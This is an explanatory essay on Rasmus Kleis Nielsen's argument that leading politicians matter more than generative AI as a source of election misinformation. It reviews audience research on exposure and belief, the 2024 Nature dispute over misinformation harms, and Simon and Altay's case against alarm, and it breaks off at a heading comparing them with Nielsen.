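# Rasmus Kleis Nielsen's scepticism about alarm over AI misinformation in elections

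## What Nielsen argues about AI, politicians and misinformation

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen is a scholar of political communication and a professor at the University of Copenhagen. He directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford until 2024 and is still a senior research associate there. On artificial intelligence and elections, he argues that officials worry too much about new technology and too little about leading politicians, who in his view spread the falsehoods that matter most.

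Nielsen has experience of the policy world he criticises. According to his profile at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, he served on the European Commission's expert group on fake news and online disinformation, and he has co-written the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report since 2015. He also chaired a committee that reviewed media subsidies for the Danish government.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread on purpose, for political advantage or profit. A minister who repeats a wrong figure spreads misinformation, and it is also disinformation if the minister knows the figure is wrong. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, and a chatbot is one that people talk with in ordinary language. A deepfake is a realistic fake recording,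 image or video made with AI, usually of a real person.

### The article and the alarm it answered

Voters in India, Mexico, the United States and probably Britain were due to vote in 2024, the first big election year since generative AI had reached the general public. Public authorities in several countries warned of the risks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on digital threats, expected "AI-created hyper-realistic bots" (automated accounts that pass for people) to make disinformation easier to spread and deepfake campaigns to grow more advanced. Simon and Altay, who make a similar but more detailed case than Nielsen's against the alarm in *Generative AI and elections*, describe the fear at its height as one of a "misinformation apocalypse".

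In *Forget technology — politicians pose the gravest misinformation threat*, an opinion article for the Financial Times, Nielsen used the British warning as an example of a wider habit of overlooking politics. He complained that the agency said nothing about domestic politics, and made the same complaint about the US Surgeon General's 2021 advisory on health misinformation. The advisory calls for a "whole-of-society" response but mentions neither politicians nor the misleading claims Donald Trump made as president during the pandemic, such as his promotion of hydroxychloroquine as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Nielsen wrote that policy documents repeatedly focus on the possible impact of new technologies, while academic research keeps finding that politics has an actual impact.

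The exact publication date is uncertain, but the article was out by 2 January 2024, when the technologist Ben Werdmuller (2024) linked to it on his blog under its own headline. Its opening sentence treats the big election year as already under way, while a line that Werdmuller quotes places the elections "next year". Nielsen probably wrote it in the last weeks of 2023, for publication around the New Year.

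His examples are mostly British and American. The Washington Post documented at least 30,573 false or misleading claims by Trump as president, or about 21 a day over a four-year term. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that as many as 50 members of parliament, including two prime ministers, failed to correct false, unevidenced or misleading claims in 2022 despite repeated requests. Nielsen also cites older cases. The administrations of George W. Bush and Barack Obama both obscured the state of the war in Afghanistan, and Bush's and Tony Blair's governments made false and misleading claims before the invasion of Iraq. Prominent politicians have denied that humans are changing the climate and have recommended quack cures for Covid-19. None of this needed generative AI, and most of it happened before the technology existed.

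The cyber security agency may be silent about politicians because its job is to protect the country against digital threats, and because officials who answer to ministers are badly placed to publish lists of ministers' falsehoods. That partly excuses the agency, but Nielsen's complaint still stands, since a reader who learns about misinformation only from such documents will think the threat comes from machines and foreigners. The Surgeon General's advisory is harder to excuse, because an appeal to the whole of society should include the people who govern it.

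### Why influence counts for more than volume

Nielsen's reasoning for the ranking is clearest in a post on his website, *Misinformation often comes from the top*, which lists the research that informed the article. He also gives the article's original title there and calls it "naively unworkable". It began "It's the elite, stupid" and included a call to "stop gaslighting the public" about where consequential misinformation comes from.

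Nielsen wrote in the Financial Times that there would of course be AI-generated misinformation, bots and deepfakes in the coming elections, but he disputes the inference that more misinformation will do more harm. People already have access to what he calls a "vast ocean of content", and adding false material changes little unless someone sees it, believes it and acts on it. Researchers use the word "exposure" for how much of a given kind of content a person sees, as distinct from how much exists. Generative AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but does not automatically give them an audience.

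Nielsen argues that even falsehoods that reach an audience usually fail to change people's minds. He relies on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and others, who have argued that attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail. If they are right, a flood of fake posts from unknown accounts would leave most people's opinions unchanged, as much advertising, propaganda and campaign material has.

Nielsen's argument depends on an exception for elite cues, which he writes do often influence people. An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that supporters use to decide what to believe. Few citizens have the time or expertise to judge for themselves whether a drug works or whether a foreign government is hiding weapons, but they can judge whether they trust the person telling them. They already trust a politician they support, while an anonymous account has no such trust to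 begin with, however fluent the software behind it.

Nielsen argues that AI increases the volume of falsehood, but that volume matters less than influence, and leading politicians have a kind of influence that most sources lack. He concludes that their falsehoods deserve the most attention, and that policy papers that leave them out mislead the public about where the danger lies.

Nielsen supports some steps of his argument better than others. For the claim that misinformation often comes from the top, he points to Yochai Benkler and colleagues on network propaganda, Jonathan Ong and Ross Tapsell on how people organise the production of fake news as paid work, and Neelanjan Sircar on disinformation as a form of state-sponsored violence. He adds that a reader could "look at a history book". These sources document who produces and spreads falsehoods, but they do not compare the effect of a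 politician's false statement with that of a deepfake, as his conclusion requires. His argument depends most on elite cues, yet his post names no scholar on them, although political scientists have studied such cues for decades.

Nielsen's most striking number also fits his own argument badly. The tally of 30,573 claims by Trump measures volume, which Nielsen has just said is not what counts. It shows that a president can produce a great deal of misinformation, but not how many people came to believe something false as a result. Iraq is a better example for him, because the false claims there carried the authority of two governments and accompanied a decision to go to war.

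Elite cues also have a limited effect on elections. They work best on people who already support the politician in question, most of whom were going to vote for that politician anyway. A false cue can therefore change what millions believe about a vaccine, a war or the honesty of a vote count without shifting many votes between parties. The authorities that warned about deepfakes were worried about manipulated campaigns, whereas Nielsen's examples are mainly about public health, war and climate. This difference explains some of his disagreement with the people he criticises, but he does not remark on it.

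### What he wants people to ask about technology

In a follow-up post, Nielsen corrects the newspaper's headline, "Forget technology". He writes that people need to look at root causes, not forget technology. By root causes he means how political elites use technology and how technology companies respond. Some companies treat politicians differently from other users as a matter of policy, and some perhaps do so for pragmatic reasons. He describes politicians who try to use the law to stop platforms from holding them to the same content rules as everyone else, and who attack the journalists, fact-checkers and researchers who try to hold them to account.

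His scepticism has practical implications for regulation. Requiring AI companies to label synthetic images would do nothing about a false statement that a party leader makes in person at a rally, while a rule that platforms must moderate party leaders like any other user would cover their false posts, whether or not AI had any part in them. Nielsen does not set out a programme of this kind, but his complaint points in that direction.

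Nielsen also writes that blaming populists for the problem is easy and may be partly right, but that establishment politicians have done the same. He names Blair, Bush, Kennedy and Reagan.

A year later he repeated the main point to the journalist Laurie Clarke, for a Politico article about a loss of confidence among people who study and fight misinformation. Clarke wrote that everyone blamed technology after Trump's victory and the Brexit vote in 2016, and that almost a decade of alarm followed. Nielsen told her that the most consequential misinformation tends to come from "prominent, powerful domestic actors, top politicians". The Volokh Conspiracy's *'Nobody Was Tricked into Voting for Trump'* prints excerpts from the article. Mind Matters News' *Is the social panic over "disinformation" starting to wane?* quotes it at greater length, including Nielsen's remark that politicians make many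 of these claims at campaign rallies, in televised debates and in other media coverage.

The remark about rallies and debates adds to the earlier article. If the important falsehoods spread through speeches and television as well as social media, a policy that covers only social media will miss many of them, and one that covers only AI-made content will miss more.

Still, the channel matters. Everyone watching a televised debate hears the same words at the same time, and opponents and journalists can respond. On social media, a campaign can send out a false claim within minutes and aim different versions at different groups, often unseen by those who might correct it. This is compatible with Nielsen's argument, since he asks how politicians use technology, but it weakens any reading in which only the speaker matters. The same president may do more damage with a faster and better-targeted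 channel. Nielsen's article does not settle whether targeting makes messages more persuasive, which needs to be tested in experiments.

### Does a larger threat make AI a small one?

Nielsen ranks leading politicians above AI as a source of misinformation, but that doesn't establish how serious either problem is. Smoking kills more people than drunk driving, but drunk driving is still dangerous. Politicians could be the worst source of misinformation whether AI is also a serious source or both are minor. Showing that AI matters little in elections requires separate evidence on how many people see AI-made falsehoods and how those falsehoods affect them.

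The ranking also treats politicians and AI as rival causes, although politicians can use AI. Nielsen recognises this in the passage that Werdmuller quotes, where he follows his concession about bots and deepfakes by saying that "the key question" is how politicians will use them. This point changes the argument, because a campaign that uses generative AI to produce a hundred versions of a false claim, each in the voter's own language and under the candidate's name, combines cheap production with the kind of trust that Nielsen thinks persuades people.

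Politicians in India used deepfakes in their own material during the 2024 general election, according to *Artificial intelligence and elections*, an encyclopaedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki and therefore a thin source. CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the misuse of AI in elections during 2025 and found that the actions of some political parties were making it worse. Both observations fit Nielsen's view of who is responsible. They fit less well with the idea that attention to AI distracts from politicians, since in these cases studying one means studying the other.

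Elite cues suggest a second way for AI misinformation to influence voters, which Nielsen does not discuss in his post. If people believe a claim because a politician they trust made it, a forger gains by making it seem that the politician did. A deepfake of a party leader exploits the leader's standing with supporters, at least until the leader denies it. Prominent people can issue denials quickly and news media will carry them, so the effect may be brief. But a fake that circulates on the eve of a vote only has to work briefly, and local candidates cannot count on the same coverage for their denials.

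The premise that mass persuasion mostly fails may also go out of date sooner than the rest of Nielsen's argument. It rests on studies of campaigns in which people wrote the messages and usually sent the same ones to large audiences. A chatbot can hold a long conversation with a single voter and answer that voter's objections. When Nielsen wrote, hardly anyone had measured the effects of such conversations.

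### Short-term hype, long-term change

Nielsen has never dismissed generative AI in general. In *How the news ecosystem might look like*, a 2024 essay that grew out of a scenario for an Open Society workshop on journalism, he looked five to fifteen years ahead. He thought it unlikely that generative AI would have anything like the impact "the current hype suggests" in the short term, and it looked to him like a bubble. But bubbles leave something behind, as the dot-com crash did, and he expected investment to continue, the technology to improve and more people to use it, so that eventually "the impact will be profound".

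The essay is about the news business and doesn't discuss elections, but in it Nielsen distrusts forecasts that look only at producers, as he does with misinformation. Technology companies can pour billions into a product, he writes, but the supply has to meet a demand before it transforms anything. He lists blockchain, the "Metaverse", smart speakers and virtual reality as cases in which investors had promised a transformation. Misinformation researchers make a similar distinction between the amount of false material people produce and the public's appetite for it.

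Nielsen foresaw "AI pragmatism" on the demand side. People would use AI tools they did not especially trust because they found them useful, as they already do with search engines and social media. Most of this use would come through products they already had, such as browsers, office software and phones, and eventually they would hardly notice the AI in them. On the supply side, he expected platforms and "promoters", a group in which he includes political actors, to embrace the technology. He thought news publishers would mostly use it to cut costs and would lose more ground.

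That forecast is hard to reconcile with a relaxed reading of the Financial Times article. If political actors take up generative AI while independent news media grow weaker, politicians who mislead will have better tools and fewer people to contradict them. Nielsen does not draw this conclusion in the essay. The two texts are compatible as long as the article's reassurance covers only the elections that were then approaching and the essay covers the decade after them. Someone who quotes the article in 2026 as a permanent verdict on AI is taking it further than Nielsen did.

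### His later statements, and how few concern AI in elections

Since then Nielsen has written often about AI but very little about its role in elections. In October 2025 he reported on his Bluesky account, rasmuskleis.bsky.social (2025), on a six-country survey he had carried out with Felix Simon and Richard Fletcher. They asked people whether generative AI would improve or worsen their dealings with various sectors. Optimists outnumbered pessimists for science and search engines, but the reverse was true for news media, government and "especially" politicians. The public seems to share some of his suspicion about who will be using the tools, although a survey of expectations is not evidence of what politicians have done with them.

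A week later he shared an investigation by the publication Indicator, which had found 101 TikTok accounts impersonating CNN, Telemundo and other news outlets. Their posts, which included fake immigration arrests and AI-made videos about world affairs, had drawn more than 200 million views. Nielsen called it actual fake news and blamed "commercial spammers partying like it is 2016". So he does not deny that AI-made fakes can reach large audiences, but he treats these as an old kind of commercial spam on a new platform. The view count is some evidence against the idea that extra content goes unnoticed, though it measures exposure rather than belief.

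In November 2025, Nielsen wrote a column for the Danish newspaper Politiken about Zohran Mamdani's victory in the New York mayoral election. He was struck that Mamdani, a democratic socialist, had campaigned wholeheartedly on "arch-capitalist" social media platforms and seemed to find them a better way to convey his message than dealing with news media. The column examined how a politician uses technology, as Nielsen had recommended, but it was about social media rather than AI and did not warn about falsehoods.

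His research record has the same gap. *Articles+more*, the publication list on Nielsen's website, runs into 2026 but includes nothing on Denmark's parliamentary election that year. Its one item on AI and a particular election is a test, with Simon and Fletcher, of how chatbots answered questions about the British general election of 2024. He also wrote a Danish report in 2025 on how people in Denmark use generative AI. The Digital Democracy Centre's *DDC Publications* includes a research report on platforms, fragmentation and AI in the 2026 Danish election, but seven other researchers wrote it. Nielsen's list leaves out his newspaper columns, so he may have commented on the election in Danish.

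Nielsen's reputation as a sceptic about AI in elections therefore rests on one opinion article, a blog post explaining it and a few remarks to a reporter, all supported by a large body of research on news and audiences.

Nielsen thinks there is good reason to worry about misinformation, but that officials have directed the worry at the wrong people. He does not call the alarm a moral panic, the sociologists' term for public alarm about a supposed threat that is out of proportion to the evidence for it. People who use the term usually mean that the public should worry less. The phrase does not appear in his follow-up post or in his essay on the news ecosystem, and the word "panic" in the Politico article comes from the headline.

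## What studies of audiences show about exposure and belief

Nielsen's view that a larger supply of falsehoods need not do more harm depends on how much false material people see and how readily they believe it. He has helped to measure both. Some of the studies track visits to websites, some ask people what they see and trust, and some examine who spread claims that fact-checkers had already rated false. The main studies predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

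### Visits to unreliable sites

Altay, Nielsen and Fletcher (2022), in *Quantifying the "infodemic"*, followed news audiences in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. They used ratings of 3,592 outlets from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine standards of credibility and transparency. NewsGuard calls an outlet "generally untrustworthy" if it scores 60 or less. The audience-measurement firm Comscore supplied data on an estimated 905 billion visits, and Google helped pay for access to that data. Data on 54 billion likes, shares, comments and other reactions on the outlets' Facebook pages came from CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook owned.

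In 2020, untrustworthy outlets received 2.3% of visits to news sites but 14% of Facebook engagement with news outlets. Outlets that repeatedly published false content, a narrower group, received 1.4% of visits and 6.8% of engagement. The figures differed a great deal between the four countries.

| Share in 2020 | US | UK | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, untrustworthy outlets | 3.4% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
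| Visits, outlets repeatedly publishing false content | 0.9% | 0.02% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Facebook engagement, untrustworthy outlets | 20.3% | 2.1% | 24.8% | 8.7% |
| Facebook engagement, outlets repeatedly publishing false content | 5.8% | 0.9% | 12.0% | 8.4% |

The British figures are very reassuring, with roughly one news visit in a thousand going to an untrustworthy site, but the French figures are not. The 2.3% figure should not be read as a finding about social media, because on Facebook in France and the United States untrustworthy outlets drew between a fifth and a quarter of all engagement with news outlets. Engagement doesn't measure exposure either, since people scroll past far more posts than they react to, and CrowdTangle did not show how many people had seen a post.

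The World Health Organization warned in 2020 that an "infodemic" of unreliable information was accompanying the coronavirus. Altay and colleagues found that visits to news sites rose by about 22% that year, and that the more trustworthy outlets gained most in the United States, Britain and France. On Facebook, trustworthy outlets gained most only in Britain. In the United States, engagement with untrustworthy pages grew by 51% and engagement with trustworthy ones by 25%, although the difference was not significant in the study's statistical model.

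Their web figures agree with earlier estimates, which put "fake news" sites at between 0.7% and 6% of people's media diet on average. Exposure is very uneven, however. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of Twitter users were exposed to 80% of the fake news there during the 2016 American election. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* cites this result in arguing for help aimed at the over-exposed few instead of general debunking campaigns.

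### Distrust is not the same as skill

In *News you don't believe*, Nielsen and Graves (2017) examined what ordinary people mean by fake news. They used survey data from the United States, Britain, Spain and Finland, and held eight focus groups of six to eight people each in the same countries. Participants rarely mentioned invented stories presented as news. They talked instead about poor journalism, propaganda (including lies by politicians) and misleading advertisements, and saw the difference between fake and real news as one of degree. A woman in New York defined fake news as "news that you don't believe is real".

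Participants blamed some of the news media for publishing misinformation, some politicians for adding to it and some platforms for helping to spread it. They often mentioned Donald Trump, including in groups outside the United States. So the public shares Nielsen's suspicion of politicians, but it also blames journalists, which his Financial Times article did not.

In the survey data, fewer than half of online news users in the United States and Britain thought that most news could be trusted most of the time, and people who distrusted the news media seldom trusted social media instead. Nielsen and Graves call this attitude "generalized scepticism". They also point out that people who have fallen for a false story do not report it as false, which is a problem for any study of this kind.

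Scepticism can protect people from falsehoods, but it can also lead them to reject true information. Someone who reads ten true headlines and ten false ones and rejects all twenty has avoided every falsehood but shown no ability to tell the two apart. To measure that ability, researchers have to compare how often people accept true items with how often they accept false ones.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experiments on how people judge true and false news. Participants could tell the two apart, and when they erred, they tended to doubt true stories more than believe false ones. They were more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but Pfänder and Altay found no evidence that this made them worse at telling true news from false. They conclude that getting people to accept true news would help more than getting them to reject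 more false news.

That conclusion supports Nielsen's scepticism, with some reservations. People are more on their guard when an experiment asks them to judge news than when they are browsing on their phones in the evening. Fact-checkers had already caught the false items, so the result can't be extended to a convincing synthetic recording. *Unravelling Misinformation in Politics* (2025), the introduction to a special issue of an elections journal, also describes a separate review of 31 American experiments, which found that political identity strongly predicts how well people distinguish true headlines from false ones.

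### Hearing a falsehood without believing it

Some researchers have worried that news media worsen misinformation by repeating false claims to debunk them. Nielsen, Altay and Fletcher tested this by surveying a panel of 4,732 people in Brazil, India and Britain in January and February 2022. The second survey included false claims about Covid-19 that had emerged since the first, so the researchers could see who had picked them up.

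Nielsen reports in *Can news help?* that in India and Britain, two of the three countries studied, people who followed the news more became aware of more false claims. They did not become more likely to believe them in any of the three countries, and in Britain they became less likely to. Use of digital platforms mostly had no significant effect either way. If exposure led straight to belief, the people who followed the news most should have ended up more misinformed.

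Nielsen writes of news use having "effects", which is a stronger claim than a panel survey can establish. The researchers adjusted for political interest, education and trust in news, but keen news followers may differ from other people in unmeasured ways. The Indian survey was only in English, so it covers a small, well-off part of the country. The main result has held up in new places, though. In *News Informs and Boosts Discernment*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) ran a similar panel of 3,395 people in France and Germany, without Nielsen, and concluded that the results reinforced the original findings.

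The panel results are also relevant to Nielsen's argument about elite cues. In Brazil, where some right-wing politicians had spread misinformation about Covid-19, people on the right were more likely than those in the centre to believe false claims. Political orientation made no significant difference in India. The Brazilian result could mean that supporters were following their leaders, or that politicians were repeating what their supporters already thought.

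Single messages seem to have little effect on beliefs. In one experiment in the special issue, a one-sided mock news story about voter fraud did not significantly change how much fraud Americans thought there was. In another, a short text about the Trump campaign and Russia had no significant effect on beliefs about Russian interference. Participants' existing loyalties and beliefs predicted their answers much better. The editors had invited papers with null results, so the issue is not a neutral sample of the field, though journals usually favour papers that find effects. Reading one mock article is also not comparable to hearing a party leader make the same accusation for months.

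### Who spread the Covid-19 claims

*Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation*, a 2020 Reuters Institute study by Nielsen, J. Scott Brennen, Felix Simon and Philip Howard, best supports Nielsen's claim about elites. The researchers took 225 English-language claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading between January and March 2020, and coded each by type, content and source. Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people had made or spread 20% of the claims, but those claims attracted 69% of the social media engagement.

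People often quote the two percentages together, but they come from different samples. The researchers could find engagement data for only 145 of the claims, and 15% of those, about 22, came from prominent people. Those claims drew more than two thirds of the likes, comments and shares, so the imbalance is greater than the two percentages suggest. On average, a claim from a prominent person drew around twelve times as much engagement as a claim from anyone else. With so few claims from prominent people, though, a few very popular posts could account for most of that engagement.

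The "prominent" category includes celebrities and an American technology entrepreneur as well as elected politicians, so the 69% is not the politicians' share alone. Well-known people also get more engagement than unknown ones for any claim, true or false, and a like or an angry comment does not show that anybody was persuaded. But the figure omits television, where Trump made some of his false statements about the virus, and in that respect it probably understates how far prominent people's claims travelled.

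Brennen, Nielsen and their colleagues found no deepfakes in the sample. Most of the claims (59%) twisted or relabelled something real, such as a 2017 photograph of a Texas supermarket shelf presented as pandemic panic buying, while 38% were entirely made up. The researchers describe the difference in engagement between the two kinds as statistically significant, but the test result they print (t = 1.241) is well below the usual threshold, so either the number or the description is wrong. The absence of deepfakes was a useful corrective in 2020, but it has little bearing on 2026, when anyone with a phone can make one.

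The four authors were more cautious than Nielsen was later in the Financial Times. They warned against underestimating misinformation from ordinary people, much of which probably spread in private groups and messaging apps that they could not see. They also wrote that misinformation about the virus had "no single root cause".

### What people make of generative AI

Nielsen's more recent surveys are about AI itself. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) gives a full account of the one he described on Bluesky. The polling firm YouGov questioned about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. Nielsen and Fletcher had run a survey in the same countries a year earlier. Over that year, the share of people who used generative AI to look for information in a given week more than doubled, to 24%. Weekly use for news also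 doubled, but only from 3% to 6%.

People's use of AI outpaced their trust in it. Only 29% said they trusted ChatGPT, the best-known system, and 19% trusted Google's Gemini, according to MediaPost. People expected AI to make news cheaper and faster to produce but less transparent and less trustworthy. Their answers also reflected their general attitude to the media. Among people who strongly trusted news, 57% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, compared with 19% of those who distrusted news. Much of the apparent opinion about AI may reflect long-standing scepticism about institutions.

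The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that across the nine countries 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, while only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The added countries cannot easily explain the rise in use from 24%, because if the original six had stayed at that level, the three new ones would have needed to average about 66%.

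*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents had seen a label in the past week identifying content as AI-made. This figure does not measure exposure to AI-made falsehoods, because most labelled material is presumably harmless and people who set out to deceive leave the label off.

The institute's annual Digital News Report, which covers many more countries, put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% in 2026, up from 7% the year before. Of those who use them, 44% trust AI-generated news and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Overall trust in news was 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Chatbot users are a minority, but they are not especially wary of AI-generated news and seldom check its sources, which weakens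 the idea that public scepticism will protect people from AI's mistakes.

### The 2024 dispute in Nature

In June 2024 Nature published two articles that seemed to contradict each other. A review of the research, *Misunderstanding the Harms of Misinformation*, concluded that exposure to misinformation was "low" and "concentrated among a narrow fringe", as quoted in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*. A commentary argued that online misinformation is an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. The Scientific American article suggests that most researchers agree there is a serious problem but disagree about what it is.

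The review rejected three popular claims: that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are mainly to blame for it, and that social media are a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. It attributed more of the problem to political elites and traditional media, much as Nielsen does. But low average exposure does not rule out a large threat, since a fringe of 1% in a country of 200 million adults is two million people.

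J. M. Berger, who studies extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, made this objection within days. Berger (2024) was reacting mainly to a newsletter that used the review to suggest that the "misinformation panic" might be over. He listed harms that he thought no one could call small, including the return of measles, bomb threats against children's hospitals after online rumours about transgender care, and about 232,000 American deaths that may have resulted from reluctance to take Covid-19 vaccines.

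Berger also disputes the distinction between online misinformation and misinformation from elites. Politicians and journalists are among the heaviest users of social media, and they repeat claims they find there on television. A claim in a post that few people read can reach millions if a presenter repeats it, but the post's view count will not include those viewers. He argues that vaccine misinformation began online and then spread to elites, and notes that Trump at one point urged people to get vaccinated. He accepts that political elites and television were clearly the biggest factors in the belief that the 2020 election was stolen.

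Defenders of the review can reasonably reply that people who seek out fringe material often hold fringe views already, so heavy exposure may follow from belief as well as cause it. Misinformation also did not cause every death from vaccine reluctance, because people had other reasons to hesitate. If the harm is concentrated among heavy consumers, efforts to reduce it should focus on them and those who supply them, a conclusion Berger could accept.

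His point about upward flow is harder to answer, and it bears directly on Nielsen's scepticism. A study of Brazil's 2022 election in the special issue found that grassroots activists and political elites built up false stories together, each influencing the other. Where that happens, misinformation doesn't come only "from the top". AI-made material could matter in the same way if a politician or presenter picks it up, even if very few voters see the original.

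### What the measurements leave out

Lists of unreliable sites rate whole outlets rather than individual stories. Fox News, with a NewsGuard score of 69.5, counts as trustworthy, although Nielsen has noted that watching it is associated with belief in conspiracy theories. It received 4.9% of American news visits between 2017 and 2021, more than all the untrustworthy outlets combined (3.4%). Raising the threshold for trustworthiness by ten points would more than double the untrustworthy share, even if people read the same things.

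The lists also miss false claims by politicians. If a president says something false at a rally and a respected newspaper reports it without correction, the tracking data record a visit to a trustworthy source. The low figures therefore support Nielsen's claim that obscure fake-news sites have small audiences, but not his claim that politicians do more damage, because this method does not detect what politicians say.

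Altay and colleagues could count Facebook reactions only on news outlets' own pages. Their data left out personal posts, group discussions, memes and pages that Facebook had banned, such as that of the conspiracy site Infowars. Almost no research method captures private messages.

Habits have also changed since 2020. Social media and video networks have overtaken news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used source of online news, with 54% of people using them, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). A log of website visits would not record the fake news accounts on TikTok that Nielsen described as commercial spam, or a false answer from a chatbot.

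Many people say they see a great deal of misinformation on social media, much more than the tracking data suggests. Part of the gap comes from how people define misinformation. Someone who counts party spin and sloppy reporting, as the focus groups did in 2017, will see misinformation every day without visiting a site on NewsGuard's list. Data from inside the platforms can narrow the gap, and the results can be surprising. One study in the special issue used Facebook data from the 27 EU countries and Britain, and found that women aged 35 to 44 were the people most exposed to misinformation during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

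## Simon and Altay's case and the record of recent elections

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have both worked with Nielsen, and have done more than he has to apply the research on audiences to generative AI. Simon co-wrote the 2020 study of Covid-19 claims and the surveys on AI and news. Altay co-wrote the studies of web traffic and of false claims in Brazil, India and Britain. When their blog post *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* appeared in 2025, Simon was a research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute and Altay was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zurich.

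### Demand and attention

Simon and Altay first made their case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), written with Hugo Mercier, whose work Nielsen also relies on. They respond to three fears about generative AI: that it will increase the amount of misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader. They set aside a fourth fear, that chatbots will mislead well-meaning users by mistake, because they saw no clear way for such errors to pose a significant risk to society.

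They answer the concern about quantity in terms of supply and demand. More misinformation would raise consumption only if falsehoods were scarce or if people wanted more of them than they could find, and they think neither is true. Misinformation costs little to make and is rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. Heavy consumers have the same access as everyone else, but they are more likely to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans. Similarly, people can find conspiracy theories online in any country, but these theories are more popular where there is more corruption.

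Attention is also limited. Someone who spends an hour a day on the news will not spend two just because AI has produced more of it. So a new falsehood has to displace something else they would have seen, possibly an older falsehood on the same theme.

This reasoning works best for material that people go looking for. A campaign that buys airtime reaches voters who never asked for its message, so low demand does not protect them. For advertising, Simon and Altay have to rely on a separate claim, that political messages seldom change votes. The market comparison also treats one falsehood as a substitute for another. A voter who suspects a candidate of corruption can find many vague accusations, but these are no substitute for a recording of the candidate confessing. The 2023 paper argues that the broad narrative matters more than the particular content, which is plausible for committed partisans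 but less so for undecided voters.

On quality, the paper points out that Photoshop has made convincing fake images possible for decades, and that many propagandists don't bother with them. It also calculates that, because people see far more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance in favour of misinformation. But the calculation compares totals for the whole public, and better journalism for one reader does not undo a falsehood that another believes.

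On personalisation, the three authors argued that AI makes a tailored message cheaper to write but no cheaper to deliver, and that language models had no direct information about their users. The second reason was out of date within about two years. By 2025, Simon and Altay themselves reported that ChatGPT and Gemini could remember users' preferences, and that models could guess people's location and occupation from what they wrote. They kept their conclusion but gave other reasons for it.

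### Six claims in 2025

Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, returns to the three fears and adds three more. It starts from research on ordinary campaigning. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found very small effects on turnout.

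On quantity, Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates, although they see no reason why it should do better there than other content. They also argue that the source of content matters more than its quality, so a blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a flawless one from an ordinary user. AI, they add, can do little to make a source look more trustworthy.

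Simon and Altay's argument on personalisation now rests partly on how campaigns use AI. After the 2024 American election, the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs found that most campaign teams had used it only for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and managing events. Many staff did not know how to do more with it. That explains why campaigns did little with AI in 2024, but the limit may be temporary because staff can learn.

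The fourth claim is that people who get their election information from chatbots will be misinformed. Simon and Altay reply that friends and relatives also get things wrong, and people cope. Their comparison does not account for scale, because a popular chatbot can give the same wrong answer to far more voters than one friend or relative can.

The fifth is that realistic fakes will make people doubt genuine evidence. Politicians could then dismiss a real recording as AI-made, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Simon and Altay accept the risk but think AI adds little to it. Donald Trump was already questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017. Simon and Altay also report a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made participants find all types of media less credible, even after they learned that the content was fake.

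The last claim is that people who grow attached to AI companions might adopt political views from them. Simon and Altay compare these attachments with long-term couples, who mostly agree about politics because they chose partners with similar views. There is little evidence that partners change each other's political views, so Simon and Altay doubt that AI companions will be more persuasive. The comparison is ingenious but weak, because couples who agreed from the start have little to persuade each other about and so reveal little about persuasion between a person and an AI companion who disagree.

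### Whether the alarm does harm

Simon and Altay see the fears as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and institutions overreact to each new technology. They suggest several reasons why this happened with AI. Companies benefit when people believe their products are powerful, bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones, and politicians can use a technological threat to avoid harder subjects. They also acknowledge that some people are sincerely concerned, especially those who have seen governments use digital tools for surveillance or to spread hate.

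Simon and Altay warn that the alarm could damage elections. Voters who keep hearing that AI is corrupting the process may refuse to accept an honest result, particularly a close one. In a survey about the 2024 presidential election, four in five respondents were worried about AI's role in election misinformation. Those who followed more news about AI worried more, but this is only a correlation, and anxious people may seek out such news. Simon and Altay expect any effect to be small compared with the long decline of trust in institutions.

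They also concede that the warnings may have done some good. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, experts partly credited safeguards and legislation with limiting harmful AI content in 2024. If the experts are right, the warnings helped to limit that content, and sceptics cannot cite the relative lack of it as proof that the warnings were unnecessary.

### How they differ from Nielsen

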